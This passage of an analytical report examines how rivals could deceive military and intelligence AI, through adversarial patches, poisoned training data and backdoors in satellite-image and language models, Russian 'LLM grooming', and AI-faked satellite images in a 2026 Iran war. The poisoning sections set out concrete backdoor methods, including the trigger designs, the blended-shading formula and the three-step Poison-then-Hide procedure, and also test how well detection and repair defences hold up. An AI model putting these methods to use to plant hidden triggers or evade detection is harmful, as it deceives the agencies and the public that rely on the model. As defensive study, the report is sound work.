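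Simpson also describes a way to hide preparations for war without using any physical object. If an air force learns that a rival's system treats a sudden rise in transport flights as a sign of attack, it can prepare while keeping the number of flights just below the alarm level. Armies have long deceived human analysts in similar ways. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before attacking across it in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise.

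### Defences and what they cost

A person who looks at an image of a patched truck will see a truck, but it is hard to get someone to look at an image that the software did not flag. One way is to send people a random sample of the unflagged images. If they check 1 percent of them and the patch fools the software every time, they still have about a 40 percent chance of seeing the truck at least once after 50 images of it. But an agency with a million unflagged images a day would need people to examine 10,000 of them.

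Software can do part of this. Because patches are sensitive to scale, Zhang and colleagues recommend running detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, and sending the image to a person if the results disagree. This takes extra computing and perhaps extra models, but little human time. It would probably have defeated RAND's own patches. Patches designed to survive changes of scale, like those of Bagley and colleagues, would be a harder test. Woo and Lee also suggest software that looks for unusual patterns on vehicles. If such software found a patch, the patch would do its owner more harm than good, because it would point to something worth hiding.

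Several types of sensor give stronger protection, since a printed pattern does nothing to radar or to intercepted radio signals. How much they help depends on the rule for combining them. In an invented example, three independent sensors each miss a hidden launcher 30 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time:

| Report a launcher when | Launchers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
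| Any one sensor detects it | 2.7% | 14% |
| At least two detect it | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three detect it | 66% | 0.01% |

The last rule helps a rival who wants to hide, and the first helps one who wants to plant dummies. An agency can partly avoid the choice by pointing another sensor at the place after a single detection, but this takes time and uses satellites needed for other tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently. A patch affects only the camera, but a shed blocks both the camera and the radar. Zhang and colleagues cite as a warning a fatal 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser sensors struck a pedestrian. The software reclassified her at least six times in under six seconds, each time discarding the record of her earlier movement. They recommend that a system keep a continuous record of each object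 and match new detections to it, even when the sensors disagree about what the object is.

Repeat passes can help expose both patches and dummies. A second picture from another angle may show the patch at a slant where it no longer works, and a launcher that has not moved or left a tyre track in a month is probably a dummy. Video gives many more chances to detect a patched vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a patch that worked in 99 percent of frames would still reveal the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. That overstates the chance of detection if successive frames are almost identical, because a patch that fools the model in one frame will usually fool it in the next. Satellites are limited by the time between passes, since a real launcher can drive away before the next one.

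An agency might also keep spare models in case a rival steals the one in use. Zhang and colleagues tried this by dividing the training data among three models. Each model was weaker because it had less data, and a black-box attack cut its accuracy to between 10 and 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. Retraining after an attack is more promising. Zhang and colleagues expect a fix to take days or weeks to develop and hours to install, but work can't start until someone notices the attack. They say detection depends on luck, statistical warnings and how often people make spot checks.

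## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Retraining can repair a model that a rival has learned to fool, but it also gives the rival another chance to poison the training data. The rival would act months or years before the deception takes effect, and the poisoned model can still pass ordinary accuracy tests. Researchers have poisoned models that classify satellite images and models that write text. There appears to be no public record of anyone poisoning an intelligence agency's model.

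A poisoner can make a model less accurate, plant a backdoor in it, or fill the public web with false claims that language models learn or look up.

### How a fault passes the tests

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker gets into a collection of labelled satellite images, picks 300 pictures of missile launchers, adds a white square beside each launcher and changes the label to "fuel truck". The model still learns what a launcher looks like from thousands of untouched pictures. But because only the square sets the 300 apart, it also learns to label a launcher beside a white square as a fuel truck.

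The developers then test the model on images they kept out of training. None of these shows a launcher beside a white square, so the model scores as well as a clean one. If some of the attacker's pictures ended up in the test set, the test would count the model's wrong answers as correct because they would match the false labels. Later, the attacker's army spreads a white sheet beside each real launcher to make the model misidentify it.

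An adversarial patch has to exploit whatever the finished model already responds to, which usually takes a fine pattern that blurs when seen from high altitude. An attacker who poisons the training data can avoid this problem by teaching the model to respond to a large, plain trigger.

An attacker can make a model less accurate without using a trigger, but accuracy tests are more likely to reveal this kind of attack. Concentrating the damage can reduce that risk. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) attacked software that judges whether mutations in a cancer-related gene are harmful by reversing the training labels for one region of the gene. The chance that the software ranked a harmful mutation in that region above a harmless one fell from 85 percent to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. In another region, it fell only from 85 to 79 percent.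 The team thinks a tester might blame the overall drop, from 89 to 66 percent, on noisy data.

That attack changed almost half of all the labels, so it was not subtle. But a model that recognises a hundred kinds of object could fail on one of them with little effect on its average score. Testers need a separate score for each kind of object that a rival might want to hide.

### Experiments on satellite images

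In *Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks*, Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022) reported what they describe as the first backdoor tests on models trained with satellite data. Their trigger was a 25-by-25-pixel white square. The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending largely on which categories they tried to make the model confuse. They also tried two defences that look for unusual activity inside the model, and neither worked well.

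Anyone looking through the training images would notice the squares. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, therefore designed a trigger that people can barely see. Their program separates each image into coarse shading and fine detail. It leaves the detail alone and mixes the shading with that of a second picture, the trigger:

new shading = 0.6 × original shading + 0.4 × trigger shading

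They poisoned 30 percent of the training images this way and gave each poisoned image the label of another category. They also tested Brewer's white square for comparison. These are their results for one common model on two collections of overhead images:

| Collection and attack | Correct on clean images | Wrong on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| UC Merced, no attack | 95.7% | not applicable |
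| UC Merced, white square | 83.7% | 45.1% |
| UC Merced, blended shading | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| AID, no attack | 94.7% | not applicable |
| AID, white square | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| AID, blended shading | 93.6% | 97.6% |

The last column includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. On UC Merced, the model with the white-square backdoor misclassified 16 percent of clean images, so the trigger accounts for perhaps two-thirds of the 45 percent. The blended trigger worked much better on that dataset and lowered accuracy by only two points, a drop that developers could easily overlook.

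Neither method would be simple to use against an intelligence agency. Few attackers could alter 30 percent of a large archive, although in the UC Merced test this was only 315 images. The blended trigger covers the whole picture, so the attacker must also alter the image file when the model is in use. The white square could be a real object, such as a sheet 7.5 metres across at UC Merced's resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel. A rival must therefore choose between a trigger that is easy to place on the ground and one that is hard to find in the training data.

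These models assign one label to a whole scene or to each pixel, but finding launchers requires a model that locates objects. *OOBA* describes a backdoor that makes this kind of model report an object in the wrong place.

### Shared base models

Developers increasingly start from a large model that someone else has trained. Cazares (2026), in *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models*, describes how a few organisations train general models on huge collections of Earth images, which users then adapt with small sets of their own labels. IBM and NASA offer a model called Prithvi, and Meta has trained a version of its DINOv3 model on commercial satellite images. Cazares, who works for Google's public-sector business, considers this approach a security advantage because the provider never sees the user's labels or learns what the user is looking for.

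That protects the user's secrets but doesn't help the user check the provider's work. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out that most users turn to outside models of uncertain origin because training is expensive. One poisoned base model could pass its backdoor to every agency that adapts it.

Until recently, adapting the whole model with clean data often erased such backdoors. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, built one that survives. The attack has three steps:

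1. The attacker collects a small set of images like those the user will probably have, and adapts several copies of the base model with them. A program then searches for a faint pattern that misleads all the adapted copies.
2. The attacker trains the base model to do the user's expected task well and to give a chosen wrong answer when the pattern is present.
3. Before release, the attacker trains the model to stop reacting to the pattern. This suppresses the backdoor without removing it, and the user's own clean training revives it.

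In the main satellite test, the chosen wrong answer was "parking lot". Before adaptation, the released model gave that answer for about 0.01 percent of images carrying the pattern. After adaptation, it gave that answer for 87 percent of them and classified 93 percent of clean images correctly.

The attack also worked when the attacker and the user had different collections of satellite images. With one base model, the pattern changed the answer to "parking lot" for 87 percent of the images that did not show one. The rate was 49 percent for another base model and 40 percent for DINOv2, the predecessor of Meta's current model. But the attacker has to closely predict the user's task. In one test, a backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers almost never worked after the user adapted the model to handwritten digits.

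Jin and colleagues used general image models adapted to satellite pictures and did not test a model built for Earth observation, such as Prithvi. Users adapt Earth-observation models in much the same way, so the risk probably applies to them too, but the success rates may differ. A public base model can help an attacker even if nobody has tampered with it. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) presents a way to use the public model to design images that fool models adapted from it, without knowing the user's task or data.

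### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed amount of poison was no less effective against larger models, even though they train on more data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

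Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. This was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the roughly 260 billion word fragments used to train the largest models, or 0.00016 percent.

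In two other tests, the team again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. One test made an existing model switch from English to German. The other poisoned the later training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so that the trigger made the models comply.

The result covers only simple behaviours in models far smaller than today's best. One of those behaviours, producing gibberish, is also easy to notice. A rival state might instead want a backdoor that makes a model leave one army unit out of its summaries, and nobody knows whether that would take more poisoned documents. The German backdoor faded slowly as the model trained on clean text, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

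The number of poisoned examples needed may not carry over to other kinds of data either. Koilakos and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small model that writes DNA sequences. It had no effect when poison made up 0.35 percent of the training data, and worked 96 percent of the time at about 1 percent. They think DNA needs more poison because each of its four letters carries so little information. But the test followed one model through training, so it can't separate the effect of the poison's share of the data from the effect of the number of poisoned examples.

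Koilakos and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of a web-scale dataset for about $60, partly by editing web pages just before someone copies them. That is roughly 60 times the share of poisoned data that worked on the largest models in Souly's test.

### The Pravda network

A state can plant false claims on the web without access to anyone else's systems. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It produces nothing original and seems to have few readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network might be aimed at chatbots, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming" (an LLM is a large language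 model).

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots the following month with 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 percent of their answers. The Al Jazeera opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* objects that NewsGuard did not release its prompts and had written two-thirds of them to provoke false answers. It adds that NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation even when they called the claim unverified and urged caution.

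*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites (UTS, 2025). The researchers attribute these references mainly to "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search brings up the propaganda sites.

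Both audits asked about Kremlin stories, so the gap between 33 and 5 percent probably comes from the choice of stories and chatbots, the wording of the questions and the scoring of the answers. Both audits were small, and neither estimated how often ordinary users meet such claims. The network seems able to get some false claims into chatbots' answers, but there is only weak evidence that it has changed what the models themselves learned.

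If a chatbot finds a false claim through a web search, its developer can block the site the same day. If the model learned the claim in training, blocking the site won't remove it from the model, and the developer may have to retrain it.

Data voids could be a bigger problem for intelligence analysts than for the public. Fact-checkers quickly investigate a false story about a president. But when an analyst asks a language model about a minor air base or the commander of an obscure regiment, only a handful of pages may mention the subject, and a rival could have written all of them.

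### What a rival state would need

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no rival has poisoned an intelligence model. A good backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged, and an agency that found one would have good reason to keep it secret. geoLab, the research group behind Brewer's study, says on its *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)* that relatively little is known about how vulnerable models of this kind are.

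A rival could poison training data through labelling contractors. The NGA's labelling programme probably needs a large workforce, and one bribed worker could mislabel hundreds of images. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a risk but note that researchers have studied this less than poisoning of the public web. A rival could instead break into a data supplier's archive, or publish a useful but poisoned open dataset or base model and wait for an agency's developers to adopt it. Keeping its own images off the internet doesn't protect an agency that starts from a public model.

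A state also controls much of what foreign satellites photograph on its territory. If it parks its launchers beside blue-roofed sheds for two years, a model trained on those images may learn to treat a blue roof as evidence of a launcher, even if workers label every launcher correctly. The state can then move its launchers away from the sheds to make them harder for the model to detect, or build more blue-roofed sheds to cause false alarms.

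Jacob Simpson's essay in The Forge proposes deceiving a rival's AI through its training data. Nobody has data on future wars, so developers have to simulate some of their training data from what they believe about the enemy. A state that shapes those beliefs can lead its rival to poison its own training data. For models that keep learning from live data, Simpson suggests staging false routines until the models treat abnormal activity as normal. Network intruders already do something similar when they increase their activity slowly enough that security software learns to treat it as normal.

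All these methods leave the attacker unsure of the result. The agency may discard the poisoned data, change its base model or add images from other countries that correct what the model learned. Without a copy of the finished model, the attacker can't check that the backdoor works, and testing it on the real system could expose a trigger meant for a crisis. A state would be rash to base an attack on a backdoor alone, though it might plant several and hope that one survives.

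### Records, detection and retraining

Agencies can start by recording where their data and models came from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends digital signatures, hashes (short codes calculated from a file, which change if the file does) and a list of everything that went into a model. If an agency later learns that a supplier was compromised, it can use the list to identify which models to withdraw. But a signature will still be valid if the data was poisoned before the supplier signed it.

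Developers can also screen data before training, as *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) proposes. People can catch false labels by checking samples, but if 300 labels in a million are false, a random check of 1,000 images has only about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking labels would not expose the blue roofs, because their labels are correct.

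Testers can't try every possible trigger on a finished model. A grid of 25 by 25 black or white squares alone allows about 10^188 patterns. Detection programs instead calculate which small change would push images of many kinds into the same category. Jin and colleagues tried two such programs on five adapted models containing their backdoor. One program flagged none of them, and the other flagged one but identified the wrong categories. The backdoor's pattern covers the whole image, which probably hides it from programs that look for compact patterns.

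Attempts to repair the adapted models had mixed results. Pruning removes the parts of a model that stay inactive on clean images, while MIMIC retrains the model with a second model as its guide. The trigger worked 87 percent of the time before any repair, and the table shows how often it still worked afterward.

| Repair | Straight after the repair | After more training on clean images |
|---|---|---|
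| Pruning | 20% | 48% |
| MIMIC, guided by a clean model | 0.3% | 7% |
| MIMIC, guided by a pruned model | 3% | 25% |

The figures are rough because the results varied considerably between runs, but the trigger became more effective again in every case. Pruning also cut accuracy on clean images from 93 to 62 percent. The extra training restored the accuracy, but it also restored much of the backdoor. MIMIC worked best with a model known to be clean, which an agency may not have.

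CLIP-Inspector, a defence built only for the CLIP family of image models, did much better. It flagged all five poisoned CLIP models and cut the trigger's success rate to about 2 percent, with 95 percent accuracy on clean images. Defences designed for particular models may therefore be more promising than general ones, though an attacker can choose a base model that has no such defence.

An agency can also check images while the model is in use. BackdoorIDS checks each incoming image for signs of a trigger and doesn't need access to the original training data, which outside users rarely have. The agency can also run a second model on the same images and send any that the models disagree on to a person. The second model needs a different base model and different training data, because models adapted from the same poisoned base could make the same mistake.

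## Fabricated satellite images in the 2026 Iran war

Anyone can alter a satellite picture and post it online in a few minutes, whereas poisoning a rival's AI model takes access, patience and luck. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, people used commercial image generators to add fires and rubble to genuine satellite pictures, and millions of viewers saw the results. Analysts soon exposed the best-known fakes, mostly by comparing them with real images. In the same weeks, American satellite companies began withholding new pictures of the region, which made such comparisons harder.

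### The Tehran Times image

The Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite pictures on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The post drew more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reported millions, probably because that figure includes copies that spread in other languages.

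DW identified the site in the pictures as a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, not Qatar, and matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. That match alone proves only that the newspaper used an old picture and named the wrong country. A row of parked cars showed that the "after" picture was forged. Chopra explains that the cars were in identical positions in the authentic image and the manipulated one.

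If the "after" picture were genuine, the same parking spaces would have been full and the same ones empty more than a year later, after an attack on the base. If a hypothetical car park had 20 spaces, each full half the time, the chance of a second photograph showing the same pattern would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Reserved spaces would make a match more likely, but drivers rarely stop at exactly the same angle twice.

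Buildings also changed shape between the two pictures, and ImageWhisperer, an image-checking tool, reported that the debris repeated itself and that the damage did not fit the way such radars are built. These clues are weaker evidence than the cars, because compression can also distort a building's edges and a better generator would make fewer mistakes. Anyone can check the cars against a free archive without knowing how AI images go wrong.

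Iran did attack the base in Bahrain. Genuine satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus, published by The New York Times, showed damage there, but not the damage shown in the forgery. The real attack makes the fake harder to correct, because a reader who checks whether Iran hit an American base will find that it did, and may take that as confirmation of the fake image.

### Painted aircraft, cloned smoke and older forgeries

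The fake picture of a painted aircraft silhouette mentioned earlier supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed a painting while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, noticed that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish. The news agency AFP then found that the image contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to the images they make. A later claim that Iran had confirmed the trick was also false, according to Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images*.

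Some forgers were careless. One picture of burning oil fields in Qatar still had the logo of Google's Gemini in its lower right corner. Another showed many plumes of smoke over the Ras Laffan refinery, all at nearly the same stage, because someone had copied one plume repeatedly. This second image came from an account posing as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images and says it has no account on X.

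That denial also casts doubt on a report in SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* that MizarVision posted on X a colour picture of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. The picture closely resembled one that the American company Vantor had released the same day from a satellite that photographs only in black and white. Vantor concluded that someone had used AI to colour its picture. If MizarVision really has no account on X, an impostor probably posted the colour version. The burning ship was real in either case, so a test that correctly detected AI in the image would have misled a reader who took the result to mean that the scene was invented.

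The New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-made images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. That count covers fakes of every kind, so it does not show how many imitated satellite images.

Faked overhead images are older than image generators. In 2014, Russian state television broadcast a picture of a fighter jet firing at Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine, and analysts quickly showed it was fabricated. Further reports of fake satellite images followed Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored picture appeared to show damage from a Pakistani strike on India's Adampur airbase. The analyst Damien Symon exposed it by comparing it with recent images (Strick 2026, *OSINT Field Notes #13*).

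Others have altered overhead images to hide things. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that squares of copied forest covered a Russian military site near St Petersburg on Yandex Maps, a Russian map service. The repetition was so obvious that it drew attention to the site, and other map services showed the buildings underneath. Strick thinks a less repetitive edit, perhaps one made with AI, would have been harder to spot from the image alone. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists bought an aerial picture of Volkel airbase in the Netherlands in which trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons storage area.

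### Why people trust a view from orbit

Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat says in NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) that satellite pictures were for years a "safe bet" for checking other evidence. Few organisations owned a satellite, and outsiders struggled to imitate its pictures. But anyone can edit a satellite image file like any other photograph. Brady Africk, who analyses open-source intelligence, thinks many people wrongly assume that a satellite picture must be hard to fake because it is hard to take.

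A satellite image may be easier to fake than a portrait. Google Earth and Bing Maps supply a genuine background with the right streets, roofs and shadows, so a forger has to invent only the damage. Most viewers know what a hand or a face should look like, but they have never seen a bombed building from orbit, where rubble appears as a patch of grey texture. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification in Greece, told DW that most likely nobody will notice if someone changes a small detail in a satellite image.

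### How a satellite company refutes a fake

On 29 January 2026 militants attacked the airport at Niamey, in Niger, and a picture circulated that supposedly showed its main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport that day. The company's analysts compared features on the ground and found that someone had altered the whole scene. Stephen Wood of Vantor told SpaceNews that it was "not even the right airport".

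Analysts can still check an image's claimed source without a matching picture. Established companies deliver an image with a record of the sensor, the place, the time and everyone who handled the file. The orbits of most satellites are also public, in a standard format called a two-line element. If a caption names a satellite and a time, anyone can calculate whether that satellite was above the place then. A careful forger can get around this check by naming a satellite that did pass over, but must then also make the shadows match the time of the pass.

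Genuine satellite images work best for refuting fabricated ones when they were taken shortly after the alleged event. An image taken in the morning cannot disprove a fire that afternoon. The public also has to trust the company that supplies the image, and the US government is the largest customer of the American satellite imagery companies.

### What the companies withheld in 2026

Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, so its pictures are especially useful for checking claims soon after an event. In the first days of the war, journalists used them to examine damage at American bases and a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The company then restricted access in stages. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) documents the first three stages, and later reports describe a partial reopening.

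| Date in 2026 | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days |
| 11 March | Lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld images indefinitely, back to 8 March, with exceptions case by case |
| By early July | Reopened its archive of withheld images |
| By November | Had restored access to the region only in part |

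Planet announced the indefinite hold in an email to customers, saying the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same, Reuters reported (Shakil, 2026). Vantor also restricted access, but told CJR that it was following its own policy and had received no explicit request. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless Washington asked some firms less directly than others.

SatNews (2026) described the restrictions as government-requested "shutter control". Strictly, that term refers to a condition in American satellite licences that lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security. According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. A voluntary request has much the same effect on customers, but it is not subject to the 2020 rule that limits such orders to the smallest area and shortest period necessary.

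The restrictions had not ended by July, although SatNews also wrote that month as if they had. In October the image reseller Apollo Mapping told its customers that the areas where it could not deliver detailed pictures had shrunk significantly but still existed (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). The restrictions had reached well beyond American bases, into Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

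The official reason for the hold was that Iran might use the pictures to choose targets. This is a reasonable worry about fresh images, since a day-old picture can show where aircraft are parked, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold images indefinitely. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem". Iran also had other sources, including its own satellite, and Chinese companies quickly offered pictures of the places that American companies had stopped showing. The hold therefore probably hindered journalists more than it hindered Iran.

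Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, says the loss matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Even the four-day delay of 6 March was longer than that. A forger who posts a fake picture of a burning refinery on the first day of such a delay can expect that company not to refute it until the fifth day.

The Washington Post later counted damage to American bases, starting from 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media and checking 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). The reporters also overlaid the Iranian images on the latest detailed Planet images available. They found no sign that Iran had altered its images, and counted 217 damaged structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than Washington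 had acknowledged.

Comparison with Sentinel-2 images could not rule out small alterations. A Sentinel-2 pixel is 10 metres wide at best, so a radar dome 15 metres wide fills about two pixels. The comparison can confirm that a large building burned down, but may miss a fake hole in a roof. Genuine images can also mislead if the side that releases them leaves out its misses. In older Planet pictures, the reporters found ten damaged structures that the Iranian images had not shown, so Iran's selection omitted even damage that would have made its strikes look more effective.

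### One click in Google Earth

On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users alter a satellite picture of a place by typing what they wanted to see. Google suggested harmless uses, such as planning a building or restoring Pompeii, but investigators immediately tried other uses. Henk van Ess asked for pictures of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and told NPR that the tool refused none of these requests. NPR used the tool to make pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and of a flooded US Capitol.

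In *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Matt Korda placed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. A fake like this matters more to arms control than a fake image of a burning refinery. An empty-looking silo emits no smoke and attracts no witnesses, so outsiders can check it only against another image of the same field.

Google removed the tool the next day, saying it would work on stronger guardrails. It added that the generated pictures all carried a watermark and never appeared in the version of Google Earth that other users see (Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026)). Van Ess's main objection was about trust, because people use Google Earth to check whether other pictures are true. Removing the tool made such forgeries less convenient but still possible. The forger of the Bahrain picture had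 apparently combined Google Earth and Google's AI five months earlier, without a built-in tool.

### How often anyone catches a fake

None of the fact-checks from the war measured how often people or software catch synthetic satellite images. The only figure in DW's article is a 73 percent score that ImageWhisperer gave the picture of burning oil fields in Qatar, which reflects one program's confidence about one image. Measuring a detection rate would require a test on many images already known to be real or fake. The rate can't be calculated from the exposed fakes because nobody knows how many better ones went unnoticed.

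Even a good detection rate would leave a problem. Suppose a program catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real images. How far to trust its warnings depends on how common fakes are among the 1,000 images it checks:

| Fakes among 1,000 images | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Share of warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
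| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why DW advises caution with such tools. A program that performs well on suspicious posts could do badly on an archive of mostly genuine pictures.

Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, led an early study of the problem, *Deep Fake Geography*. The team used AI to redraw the streets of Tacoma, near Seattle, with the buildings and greenery of other cities. Zhao now expects each new detection method to soon fall behind the generators, and thinks that searching for visual flaws will become less reliable as fakes improve. The parked cars suggest that comparing images with archives will remain useful for longer, although a forger who knows about this method can move the cars.

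### Real evidence called fake

A second harm is that people refuse to believe real images. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty party can dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers in 2018 named the "liar's dividend." *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how this happened after the strike on the school in Minab.

American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When the families buried the children, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. The Pentagon initially disputed responsibility for the strike. By early April, many news organisations had reported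 that a US military investigation found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

Planet's pictures of the school helped because outsiders could not reach the site. They showed disturbed ground and structural damage, and came from an American company with no reason to help Iran's government. Strick told CJR that without them the strike might have remained a contested claim. If the strike had happened a week later, the delays would have kept those pictures from journalists while the graves photograph was circulating.

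Alimardani and Rigot also show how a fake can discredit true evidence of the same kind. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a real photograph of an injured man at a hospital in Gaza. People then shared the altered version as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were artificial. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-made image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, which supposedly showed the Iranian government's killing of protesters that January. The killings were real, but when fact-checkers exposed the picture, the government gained an argument against the genuine evidence.

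These cases show that the tactic is in use, but not how well it works. Alimardani and Rigot do not measure how many people stopped believing in the graves, or whether those people would have believed any photograph from the Iranian government. Distrust of a source can matter as much as doubts about the picture itself. When the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson showed the United Nations genuine photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, his Soviet counterpart recalled a misleading photograph that Stevenson had presented the year before.

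A state caught breaking an arms agreement could use the same defence against a satellite picture. The accuser's best reply would be a second picture from a satellite that neither side controls. A request that stops several companies from releasing images at the same time would also make that second picture harder to get.

### Watermarks, provenance records and the law

SynthID very slightly changes the brightness and colour of many pixels as the generator makes an image, leaving a pattern that people cannot see but Google's software can find. A positive result is strong evidence that Google's AI made or edited the picture, but a negative result means little, because the picture may come from another company's generator or someone may have altered it by hand. Google said that anyone unsure of a picture could ask its Gemini app about it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that researchers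 quickly found this did not always work, and adds that few casual viewers would bother to check.

A camera or editing program can attach a signed provenance record to a picture, much as monitoring sensors sign their readings, and this helps to establish that the picture is genuine. The record can also show that someone used AI only to sharpen or colour the picture, which a simple "AI" label cannot. But a screenshot loses the record, and many social media sites remove it on upload, so a missing record is normal and does not suggest forgery. Records can also endanger witnesses by revealing who took a picture and where, so Alimardani and Rigot recommend tools that let people control which identifying details they share.

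The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. People who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is one, and the act's definition covers places and events as well as people, so it includes false satellite images. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, though EU lawmakers have moved to give generators already on the market some extra months. The act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

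California's AI Transparency Act requires the makers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in each image, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026. From 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to show users any provenance data they find and forbids them from knowingly removing it.

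A hostile state can ignore both laws. Neither the EU nor California can fine a foreign intelligence service, which can run a downloaded model on its own computers without a watermark or hire someone with ordinary editing software. The laws will still catch careless forgers, who were common during the war and included whoever made the painted aircraft with Google's tool. But people who get used to seeing marks on fakes may start to trust every picture without one.

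### The public and the intelligence services

Like the false warship tracks, the Tehran Times picture probably misled mainly people who could not see the site, such as newspaper readers, traders and perhaps voters deciding whether to support the war. The US Navy knew the state of its own base, and Iran's leaders presumably knew roughly what their drones had hit.

An intelligence service with its own satellites is also hard to fool this way, because a picture posted online never enters its encrypted links or its archive. The Federation of American Scientists considers online fakes unlikely to start wars or influence targeting by themselves, and expects them to cause panic and quick shifts in public opinion instead. That seems right for a well-equipped state with time to check. It is less reassuring if leaders face public anger before their analysts have reported, or if someone in power wants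 to use a false picture to justify an attack.

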